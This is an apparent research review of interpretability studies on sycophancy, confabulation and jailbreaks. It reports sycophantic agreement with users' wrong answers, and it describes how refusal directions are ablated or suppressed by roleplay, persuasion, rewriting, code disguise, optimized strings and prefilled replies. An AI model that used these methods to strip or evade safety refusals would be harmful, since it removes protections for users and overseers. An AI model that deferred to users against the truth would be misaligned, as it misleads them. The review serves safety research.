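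When multiple-choice questions came with no user opinion, Llama-3.1-8B began to favor the right answer around layers 16 to 19. When the user had first named a wrong answer, the model moved toward that answer at about the same depth and never strongly preferred the right one. This looks more like the opinion preventing the right answer from emerging than overriding it, despite the paper's title.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Seven models agreed with users' wrong opinions on 63.7% of questions on average, but this includes questions that the models couldn't answer unaided, where they had no knowledge to override. The causal test swapped activations at Llama's last layer, where the answer is nearly complete, so it can't show where the error began.

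*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* avoids both problems. It used only questions that the model could answer unaided, and replaced activations layer by layer with those from a run without the user's opinion. At around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the position where the model writes its answer, but the model didn't retrieve an answer there until layer 17. By then, the attention heads that normally retrieve the right answer were retrieving the user's.

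A small group of early "opinion heads" carries the user's view. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads but not the correct answer. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy, though in Mistral and Gemma the signal was spread over more heads. Opinion heads respond to meaning and not just to repeated words, since eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. Unlike most of the heads that Pandey studied, opinion heads promote agreement, so they are better candidates for a defect that sycophancy might share with other failures.

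When the user objected without naming an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user named one. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it. This is closer to the model knowing the answer and abandoning it. However, the model had already written that answer in its first reply, so these heads may have taken it from the conversation instead of from the model's stored knowledge.

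None of this settles whether the model is being agreeable or has been persuaded. If models treated the user's opinion as evidence, they should give an expert's opinion more weight than a beginner's, but Wang and colleagues found that claimed expertise changed the agreement rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Models also followed opinions introduced with "I believe" more often than those introduced with "they believe", by an average of 13.6 points, which suggests some special deference to the user. But Yao and colleagues measured how far the models' probabilities moved and found that models give more weight to a professor, so counting changed answers may be too crude to detect the effect of expertise.

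### Why truth probes miss sycophantic answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but on sycophantic answers the probes' AUROC was about 0.55, barely above chance. This suggests that the model doesn't register users' errors in the same way as other falsehoods.

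To build the sycophancy test, the researchers first asked the model science questions to find its default answers. They then added a biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. An example was sycophantic if the model switched to the expert's answer, and honest if the expert favored the model's default answer and the model repeated it. A probe trained directly on these examples separated the two kinds almost perfectly, so the activations do distinguish them, but along a different direction from the one for ordinary facts.

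A single probe trained on all the datasets together also did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that the model has a general truth direction as well as more specific ones, but one probe could work across datasets even if the signals had nothing in common. For example, if true and false facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the direction (1, 1) classifies all four correctly. The researchers raise a similar possibility. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction, its preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas steering along most of the specific directions strengthened it.

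Similarity between directions is also easy to misjudge. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, but the data in this study varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all the others equally, including those that are mostly noise. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by *Σ*, the covariance of the test data, which measures how much the activations vary along each direction:

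cos*Σ*(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀ*Σb* / √(*a*ᵀ*Σa* · *b*ᵀ*Σb*).

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two probes can be almost perpendicular by cosine similarity and still detect the same thing.

These results are compatible with Pandey's because a head can take part in two tasks without writing the same signal for both. Suppose a head writes (3, 0) in response to a false statement and (0, 3) in response to something else. Its importance is 3 in both cases, because the measure uses only the length of the vector. A probe along the first axis would read 3 for the false statement and 0 for the other input, so it would fail to transfer even though both tasks use the same head.

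Agreement about opinions comes close to this extreme. Pandey tested contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" and found that many of the same heads were important, but the direction they wrote was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. This is ordinary cosine similarity, so the separation may be less complete than it looks. The signals for users' factual errors and for false statements partly overlap, with an average similarity between what the top heads wrote of 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

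The two studies come closest to agreeing on the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which both tested. Pandey found a similarity of 0.44 between the model's overall directions for sycophancy and for false statements, only a little above the 0.38 that shuffled data could produce. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.59 on the model's sycophantic answers. Pandey's stronger transfer results, between 0.83 and 0.85, come from Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of models.

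The two studies also measured different things. Pandey's probe reads the end of the user's message and tests whether the user's claim is wrong. Ying and colleagues' probe reads the model's reply and tests whether the model has departed from its earlier answer. A model might represent a user's false claim the way it represents other false claims, yet represent its own agreement quite differently. Pandey offers another explanation, that trained probes pick up details specific to one task while a difference of averages keeps what the tasks share. But Pandey's successful transfers also used trained probes, so this can't be the whole explanation.

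Post-training seems to increase the separation. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In Qwen models, the change appeared only with a more strongly regularized probe. This fits the evidence that deference begins in pretraining and that post-training adds a more specific habit of giving in to users. However, a change in a model's internal representations doesn't prove that its behavior changed for the same reason.

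### Is sycophancy itself one thing?

Sycophancy may be more than one behavior, although the search for a defect behind all three failures usually treats it as one. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic agreement, in which a model adopts a user's wrong answer, from sycophantic praise, which is unwarranted flattery. They reported that an intervention can change one without changing the other in the same way. A fix for the Canberra case might therefore do nothing about flattery.

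Agreement may divide further into agreement about facts and agreement about opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* trained probes and steering directions on one and tested them on the other. The two kinds of agreement had a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct representations in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that how much they overlap depends on the model. In some models, the two representations also interfered with each other during steering, so reducing one kind of agreement could unintentionally affect the other.

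*Gotta Catch them all* proposes dividing sycophancy by apparent motive. It used instructions to make Gemma-2-9B agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 social situations. A classifier given only the replies identified the motive 57.8% of the time, while probes on the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onward. However, the model had received different instructions for each motive, so its activations could simply reflect the wording of those instructions.

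The researchers therefore removed the instructions so that the pressure came only from the situation. Probes still identified the mode 96.7% of the time, but they may have been detecting wording, which also differs between kinds of situation. All three modes shared one dominant direction and differed in weaker ones. The results fit a common core of agreement with several variations at least as well as they fit three separate mechanisms.

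Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, makes the strongest case for a single mechanism. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

*W* = Σ *s*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ,

where each part reads the direction *v*ᵢ, scales it by *s*ᵢ and writes the result along *u*ᵢ. In ten of eleven models, shrinking the dominant parts of one matrix in a single MLP block reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening them made the models more sycophantic on neutral prompts, by 18 points. The exception was Mistral-7B, where Noël had predicted from the weights that the edit would fail.

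Noël describes this as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance within the same weights, which is close to over-compliance. But the dominant parts of a matrix have the largest scaling factors, so changing them could affect a lot of other behavior. Being able to intervene effectively in one place also doesn't imply that the behavior has a single source. For example, opinion heads and the heads that respond to bare objections could both act through the same MLP block. That block would also have to affect confabulation and jailbreaks to count as a common defect.

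The clearest division so far is between caving in to a user who names a wrong answer and caving in to one who only objects, because the evidence for it comes from interventions on the same questions in the same models. In their H-neuron experiments, Gao and colleagues tested sycophancy only with a bare objection. Even if these neurons do link that behavior to jailbreaks, the link may not extend to cases where the user names a wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia.

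## Does a model decline an unanswerable question the way it declines a harmful one?

Confabulation and jailbreaks, two of the three failures, both happen when a model answers a request it should have declined. Models often open with the same apology whether they are abstaining from an unanswerable question or refusing a harmful one, so a single mechanism might produce both responses, and a weakness in it could cause both failures. Sycophancy fits this idea less well, because a model that sticks to the correct answer, Canberra, isn't declining anything.

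The evidence suggests that abstention and refusal share some mechanisms near the point where the model starts its reply, but that different conditions trigger those mechanisms. How much they share seems to depend on the model.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction, *r*, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth.

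Every layer and token position gives a different candidate, so the researchers tried them all on separate prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

Adding *r* to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests. When the researchers did this to Gemma 7B and asked it for three health benefits of yoga, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction, they scaled *r* to length 1, giving *u*, and subtracted from each activation *x* the part that lies along it:

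*x*′ = *x* − (*u·x*)*u*.

If *x* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before this change and far fewer after it.

The same edit to the weights makes the change permanent. In Qwen 7B, it raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.0% to 79.2%. In Llama-2 7B, the rate after the edit was 79.9% without the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but only 22.6% with it, so the direction doesn't account for everything that keeps a model from complying.

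In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), removing the refusal direction cut Phi-4-mini's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 12% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 87% to 2%. Removing a matched random direction, as a control, left the rates at 94% and 89%. The refusal direction also predicted when these two models would decline to engage with users who disclosed suicidal thoughts (AUROC 0.73 to 0.93), although the researchers had computed it without any such messages.

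Harmful and harmless instructions differ both in content and in how the model responds, so *r* could represent harm, declining or a mixture of the two. If it represents declining in general, it should also control how models respond to harmless requests that are impossible to answer.

### Eleven kinds of declining

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Most of the categories concern harm or policy, but three are closer to abstention. Unsupported requests need an ability the model lacks, such as transcribing audio. Incomplete requests leave out something essential, and indeterminate requests are too open or ambiguous to have a definite answer.

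The table shows the results for Gemma. The researchers took the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 and ranked them by how much more often each was active on prompts the model declined than on prompts it answered.

| Direction | Cosine similarity to harmful-request direction | Top 1,000 features shared with it | Harmless requests declined under weak, moderate and strong steering | Most common reason given under strong steering |
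|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.00 (0°) | 1,000 | 25%, 99%, 100% | Safety (100%) |
| Unsupported | 0.30 (73°) | 835 | 22%, 69%, 96% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 0.13 (83°) | 856 | 20%, 47%, 88% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Indeterminate | 0.31 (72°) | 935 | 22%, 71%, 90% | Lack of ability (92%) |

The directions are far from identical, but they are more similar than random directions, which would be almost exactly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The choice of prompts probably makes them look more different than they are. Joad and colleagues took the harmless prompts for all four directions from WildGuardMix, which also supplied the harmful requests in the first row. The unanswerable requests came from CoCoNot, so the directions for those requests also include any difference in style between the two datasets.

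The direction for CoCoNot's own harmful requests is much closer to the three unanswerable directions, with cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 (57° to 44°). These figures are probably too high, because both directions in each comparison contain the same difference in style. The true similarity may lie between these figures and the earlier ones.

The feature overlap may be weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks. It is far above the 61 or so features that two random lists of 1,000 would share, but it doesn't follow the angles. The direction from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, is roughly perpendicular to the one for incomplete requests (−0.06), yet they share 849 features. The XSTest direction is much closer to the one for CoCoNot's harmful requests (0.55), but those two share only 767. Lists of 1,000 may be too long. If only a few hundred features respond differently to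 the two kinds of prompt, the rest of each list is filler, which could be much the same every time.

### What steering and removal show

Joad and colleagues describe the 11 directions as a shared control knob, because strong steering along almost any of them makes a model decline nearly everything. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Suppose a model declines whenever its activation lies far enough along some direction *d*. Steering with strength α along a direction *r* moves the activation by α(*r·d*) along *d*, so a direction at 72° to *d* has the same effect as *d* itself if α is about three times as large. Any direction less than 90° from *d* will therefore make the model decline if the steering is strong enough.

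The differences are clearer at moderate steering strength, where the harmful-request direction made Gemma decline 99% of harmless requests and the incomplete-request direction only 47%. The incomplete-request direction in Qwen was an exception under strong steering, leaving refusal rates at about 50%, the rate the researchers had built into the test set.

Some of the similarity comes from how the researchers counted refusals. Their classifier sometimes labelled a request for clarification as a refusal, for instance when a model asked what kind of food a user's friend liked before recommending a restaurant. The replies were also quite different. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the unsupported-request direction declined by saying it was a text-based AI without a body, a reason unrelated to theft being wrong.

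In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between declining and identifying the reason, without looking inside the models. They altered questions or the accompanying documents so that the documents no longer supported an answer. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it identified the right reason in just 54.1% of cases. It also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, so general caution accounted for much of its success.

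Removing a direction is more informative than adding one because it tests whether refusal depends on that direction. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmful requests alone, removed it, and counted how many previously declined requests the model then accepted. The table's last column combines the three unanswerable categories with requests that treat the model as a person.

| Model | Declined for safety or policy, now accepted | Declined for other reasons, now accepted |
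|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |

In Qwen, both kinds of refusal seem to depend largely on the same signal. In Gemma, most of the refusals unrelated to harm survived. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers tested Llama on prompts that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have accepted some of them from the start.

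The exact shares are uncertain too. In a smaller test with 47 prompts per category, removing a safety direction from Gemma eliminated 55% to 66% of its refusals in these other categories. The harmful-request direction in the first table, which also came from WildGuardMix, removed less than 2% of Gemma's refusals overall, so two samples from one dataset can produce directions with very different effects.

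Joad and colleagues also report that a direction mixing all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals, which they take as evidence of a shared core. But in their detailed results, those figures come from other selections of prompts. The best version of the mixed direction removed 41% to 74%, depending on the model. That still suggests a shared component, but a less dominant one.

### Missing knowledge

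None of this directly tests confabulation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Joad and colleagues didn't isolate missing knowledge as a category. A model can recognize an incomplete or unsupported request from its wording. But a question about an invented footballer is well formed, so the model can only tell that it should abstain by detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

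*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) makes this comparison with 213 sets of four prompts. Each set uses one template for a prompt that calls for abstention, a prompt that calls for refusal, and a harmless, answerable control for each. In six models, three of them variants with extra training to decline, activations for the abstention and refusal prompts were less similar than those for the two controls at every layer. Shared wording therefore can't explain why abstention and refusal look alike.

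A model could use the same signal to decline unanswerable and harmful prompts even if their activations are less similar than those of their controls. Suppose both controls have the activation (10, 0, 0, 0). Missing knowledge adds (0, 1, 3, 0) and harm adds (0, 1, 0, 3), where the shared 1 is a signal to decline. The controls have a cosine similarity of 1, while the unanswerable and harmful prompts have a similarity of 101/110, or about 0.92.

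*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harm using pairs of prompts that differ in a single slot, which avoids mixing datasets. It finds that the three directions are partly shared. This agrees with the removal results in showing that abstention and refusal overlap, but neither is just a version of the other.

### How familiarity switches abstention off

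*Do I Know This Entity?* describes features for familiar and unfamiliar names, which show what might trigger abstention. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the real names. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening this feature made the chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and preventing the model from writing along the feature's direction made it decline far less often. Strengthening the opposite feature, for known names, made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss.

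To get these results, the researchers had to add a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also counted only abstentions that cited reasons such as missing information, so we can't tell whether the same feature affects refusals of harmful requests.

The features came from the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the model to abstain based on a familiarity signal it already had. The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Strengthening it reduced attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

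Anthropic's researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. An unfamiliar name like Michael Batkin strengthens these features, and nothing turns them off, so the model declines to answer. A familiar name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.

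The weakness of this arrangement is that recognizing a name isn't the same as knowing the fact that the user wants:

| | Model can recall the fact | Model can't recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Correct answer | Confabulation |
| Unfamiliar name | Needless abstention | Abstention |

Haiku made the error in the top right cell when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The familiar name weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which suppressed "can't answer", although the model apparently had no particular paper to recall. Once it had started to answer, it gave a plausible answer, a famous deep learning paper that other people had written. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

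The researchers checked this explanation by suppressing the "known answer" features in the Karpathy prompt. The "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model abstained. But the pathway explains only part of the behavior. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku abstain about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

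The same model abstains by default unless a subject seems familiar, but it refuses a request only when it detects harm. Features for particular dangers, which it seems to learn mostly in pretraining, feed into general features for harmful requests, and these trigger a refusal. Haiku confabulated about Karpathy because his name was familiar enough to turn off abstention, whereas a disguised harmful request gets through because the model doesn't recognize the harm.

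A jailbreak that only hides the harm in a request should not affect whether a model declines unanswerable questions, because that depends on familiarity. But if the jailbreak suppresses whatever the two pathways share, it might well lead to more made-up answers too, especially in a model like Qwen-7B, where removing the safety direction also removed most other refusals.

### Detecting that a question has no answer

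A model can fail to abstain even when its activations distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B separated the two kinds of question with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered looked slightly more unanswerable in its activations than those it declined.

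The data don't really support the conclusion that the model detects that a question is unanswerable and answers anyway. The answerable questions came from existing trivia and question-answering sets, while the unanswerable ones were written for the test, so the probe may have learned to recognize a style of question. Many of the unanswerable questions were also subjective or hypothetical, and a thoughtful reply to one of those isn't a hallucination.

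The model also declined 27% of the answerable questions, a slightly higher rate than on the unanswerable ones. Whether it declined had little to do with the property that the probe detected. The post includes no intervention to test whether the model uses that property.

### Errors that look like recall

The Karpathy error drew on something the model had learned about the person, and such errors are unusually hard to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls them associated hallucinations. For example, a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, since Obama lived and worked there. The paper calls errors that have little to do with the subject unassociated hallucinations, such as when a model says that Brenda Johnston, a name it has learned nothing about, was born in Portland.

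To tell associated hallucinations from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They labelled a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because correct answers can also fall below it.

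Associated hallucinations also closely resembled correct recall in other ways. The model represented the subject about as strongly, passed a similar amount of information from the name to the end of the prompt, and was similarly confident. A probe on the last token distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated ones with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probability the model gave its answer had an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.49, no better than chance, for associated ones.

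Associated hallucinations were more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of answers about the most-viewed, while unassociated hallucinations fell from 94% to 34%. People probably ask mostly about well-known subjects, so associated hallucinations may be more common in practice than in the test.

Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to abstain. They used 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with an abstention as the desired reply, and 1,000 correct answers for the model to keep. On new questions, it declined:

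- 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations;
- 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations;
- 29.5% of those that it had answered correctly.

The last two figures are nearly the same. The model learned to abstain when it had little information about the subject, but it treated associated hallucinations like correct answers.

If these rates held for the full set of questions, false answers would fall by about 73%, but 29.5% of the correct answers would also be lost. Associated hallucinations would make up 43% of the remaining false answers, up from 16%, so the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

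Training directly on associated hallucinations didn't solve this. The model then declined only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues explain that unassociated hallucinations have similar activations, so the model can learn one rule for all of them. They say each associated hallucination reflects facts about its own subject, so there was apparently no common signal from which the model could learn to abstain.

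### Why these errors aren't overridden truths

When a sycophantic model agrees that Sydney is Australia's capital, there is at least some evidence that its activations mark the claim as false. An associated hallucination, such as the answer that Obama was born in Chicago, would override the truth in the same sense only if the model had first retrieved "Honolulu" or at least registered that "Chicago" was wrong. The results suggest instead that the model simply recalls "Chicago" because it is strongly linked to Obama. Recall itself produces the false answer, so there is no earlier, correct result for a later step to override.

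By Ren and colleagues' definition of honesty, the model's statement matches its belief, and the belief is wrong. User pressure doesn't explain the error either, because there is none. Llama may still have "Honolulu" stored and produce it if the question is worded differently, which would make the error a semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' sense. But failing to retrieve a fact is different from retrieving it and giving another answer. The AUROC of 0.69 is consistent with a weak internal sign of error in some cases, but it is far too low to suggest that the model usually detects its mistake.

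Making a model more willing to abstain would therefore prevent few of these errors unless the model also abstained on many questions it could answer correctly. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources instead. That could correct a wrong answer about Obama's birthplace, but it wouldn't make the model better at refusing harmful requests.

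## Does a jailbroken model notice the harm and comply anyway?

There is some evidence that when a sycophantic model agrees with a user's error, its activations still represent the claim as false. A jailbreak would be similar if the model's activations represented a request as harmful while the model carried it out. Roleplay and persuasion seem to work roughly this way. Disguised requests are less similar, because the activations often don't represent the request as harmful until the model has started writing its response.

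### Separating harm from refusal

The refusal direction could represent that a request is harmful, that the model will decline it, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by reading the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers that separate the instruction from the reply. Models refused much less often without those markers, which suggested that refusal forms there.

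At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted had activations closer to those of other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it mistakenly refused had activations closer to those of other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The model therefore seems to represent its judgment of harm at the end of the instruction and its decision whether to refuse at the end of the prompt.

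Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Their conference slides illustrate the typical answers:

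| Steering | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Along the harmfulness direction (added for harmless, subtracted for harmful) | Certainly | No |
| Along the refusal direction (added) | No | No |

The most useful result, in the bottom right cell, suggests that the refusal direction does not represent harm. Adding the direction to a harmful request changed the model's answer about harm from "Certainly" to "No", apparently because "No" sounds like a refusal. If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

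A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may just promote words that express refusal, and that its effect depends on the context. If so, the direction is shallower than a decision to decline, which strengthens the case that it isn't a judgment of harm.

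The harm signal also remained after further training taught models to accept harmful instructions. A model can therefore learn to comply without losing much of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Refusal itself may involve several signals. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for cones, which contain every sum of the form

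*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₖ*b*ₖ, with every *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0,

where the *b*ᵢ are perpendicular directions. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured attack success after ablating each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

Two directions can be perpendicular and still both control refusal, so the similarity of 0.1 in Llama 2 is weak evidence that harm and refusal are different concepts. The argument has to depend mostly on the question about harm. A jailbreak might also suppress one refusal direction and leave another active, which researchers would miss if they measured only one.

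### What roleplay changes

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for the same separation in jailbreaks that surround a plainly visible request with a persona and a scenario. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The jailbreaks cut refusal rates from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark, to an average of 0–10.4% across four roleplays.

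Let *r* be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without roleplay, and *δ* the same difference with roleplay. The researchers measured how much of the original difference survived as

*ρ* = (*δ·r*) / ‖*r*‖².

If *r* is (4, 0) and *δ* is (1, 1), then *ρ* is 4/16, or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean roleplay left the difference along *r* unchanged.

Three of the models had enough cases where roleplay removed a refusal, and enough where the model still refused, to compare the two. When roleplay removed a refusal, *ρ* in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, *ρ* at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests is therefore present at the request but has mostly faded by the time the model begins to answer.

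This is less conclusive than it looks. A transformer reads from left to right, so the part of each roleplay that follows the request can't change the activations at the request, which guarantees some of the high score there. For the same reason, the two scores don't trace one signal as it moves through the model. The setup also differed between conditions for the Llama and Qwen models, whose plain prompts included a standard system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern (0.80 and 0.11).

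The interventions are better evidence that the later tokens matter. Adding the missing difference back at those tokens restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, though the researchers tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the difference. In a stricter test on held-out requests, they replaced the output of three attention heads at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with the output from a prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points, and doing the same to random groups of heads didn't reproduce the effect.

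Steering away from the effect of the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. These edits may therefore restore refusals by making the model more likely to refuse any request, rather than by reconnecting its recognition of harm to its reply.

### Which jailbreaks hide the harm

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the harm signal at the end of the instruction and the refusal signal just after it, both at layer 27:

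- Persona framing left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Automated rewriting of the request pushed the harm signal below zero but left the refusal signal active.
- Disguising the request as a coding task suppressed both, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

With rewriting, the refusal direction was active and the model complied anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' broader conclusion that successful attacks suppress that direction. The attack may have suppressed one of the other refusal directions, or activity at such a late layer may not determine the reply.

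The results for persuasion are closer to those for personas. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. A detector they built from the harm signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe prompts. So most of those prompts still registered as harmful in Qwen2's activations, even though the model complied. The other quarter apparently didn't, so some persuasive wording may work by making the request look innocent.

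Another kind of attack uses machine-optimized text. An algorithm searches for a string that makes the model comply when an attacker adds it to a request. The string is often meaningless to a human reader. Arditi and colleagues found that such strings suppress the refusal direction and redirect the attention of heads that contribute to it. This resembles the effect of a persona, but social pressure can hardly be the cause, because the string contains no appeal or opinion. Chua and colleagues left this kind of attack out of their comparison.

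An attacker with enough control over a model can also supply the first words of its reply. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a probe for harm scored 0.91 to 0.98 on prompts where this attack worked, as high as on prompts the model refused. This is expected, since the attack adds text only after the prompt. But it shows that a strong harm signal isn't enough to make a model refuse once a compliant reply has started. Kwon attributes this to the model's ordinary tendency to continue text consistently, not to anything that specifically suppresses safety.

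| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure and personas | Often strong | Weak | Sycophancy |
| Disguise as code | Weak | Weak | Failure to recognize harm |
| Disguise by rewriting | Weak | Active in one test | Failure to recognize harm |
| Machine-optimized text | Less clear | Weak | Neither |
| Reply already begun | Unchanged | Unchanged | Sticking to an invented earlier answer |

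This sorting fits the two explanations in *Jailbroken* fairly well. Competing objectives should leave the harm signal in place and weaken its influence, while mismatched generalization should prevent the signal from forming.

A model may fail to recognize the harm in a disguised request at first and then recognize it too late. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned once the model was writing. The signal was about as strong for personas and rewriting as in ordinary harmful replies, and weaker but still distinct for requests disguised as code.

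However, that signal may only reflect that the text is about something dangerous, because the researchers computed it by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones. They also plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the plot shows the signal at its strongest.

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that harmful requests would activate both directions, before and during the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. We would expect this if a weak link between recognition and refusal were the problem. But the training also used written refusals as target replies, which could account for some of the improvement.

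### The comparison with sycophancy

The closest match is between a persona jailbreak and a user who names a wrong answer. Both have been studied in Llama-3.1-8B, so the steps can be set side by side:

| Step | User names a wrong answer | Roleplay jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may register | The claim is false | The request is harmful |
| What competes with it | The user's answer, carried by "opinion heads" | The persona, scenario and instructions for the reply |
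| Where the competition acts | From about layer 12, before the model retrieves an answer at layer 17 | Among other places, an MLP block at layer 10 and heads at layers 12 and 15 |
| What fails to appear | The right answer | The refusal |

The depths are similar, but this is weak evidence of a common mechanism because the middle layers contribute heavily to any task. Nobody seems to have checked whether the attention heads are the same.

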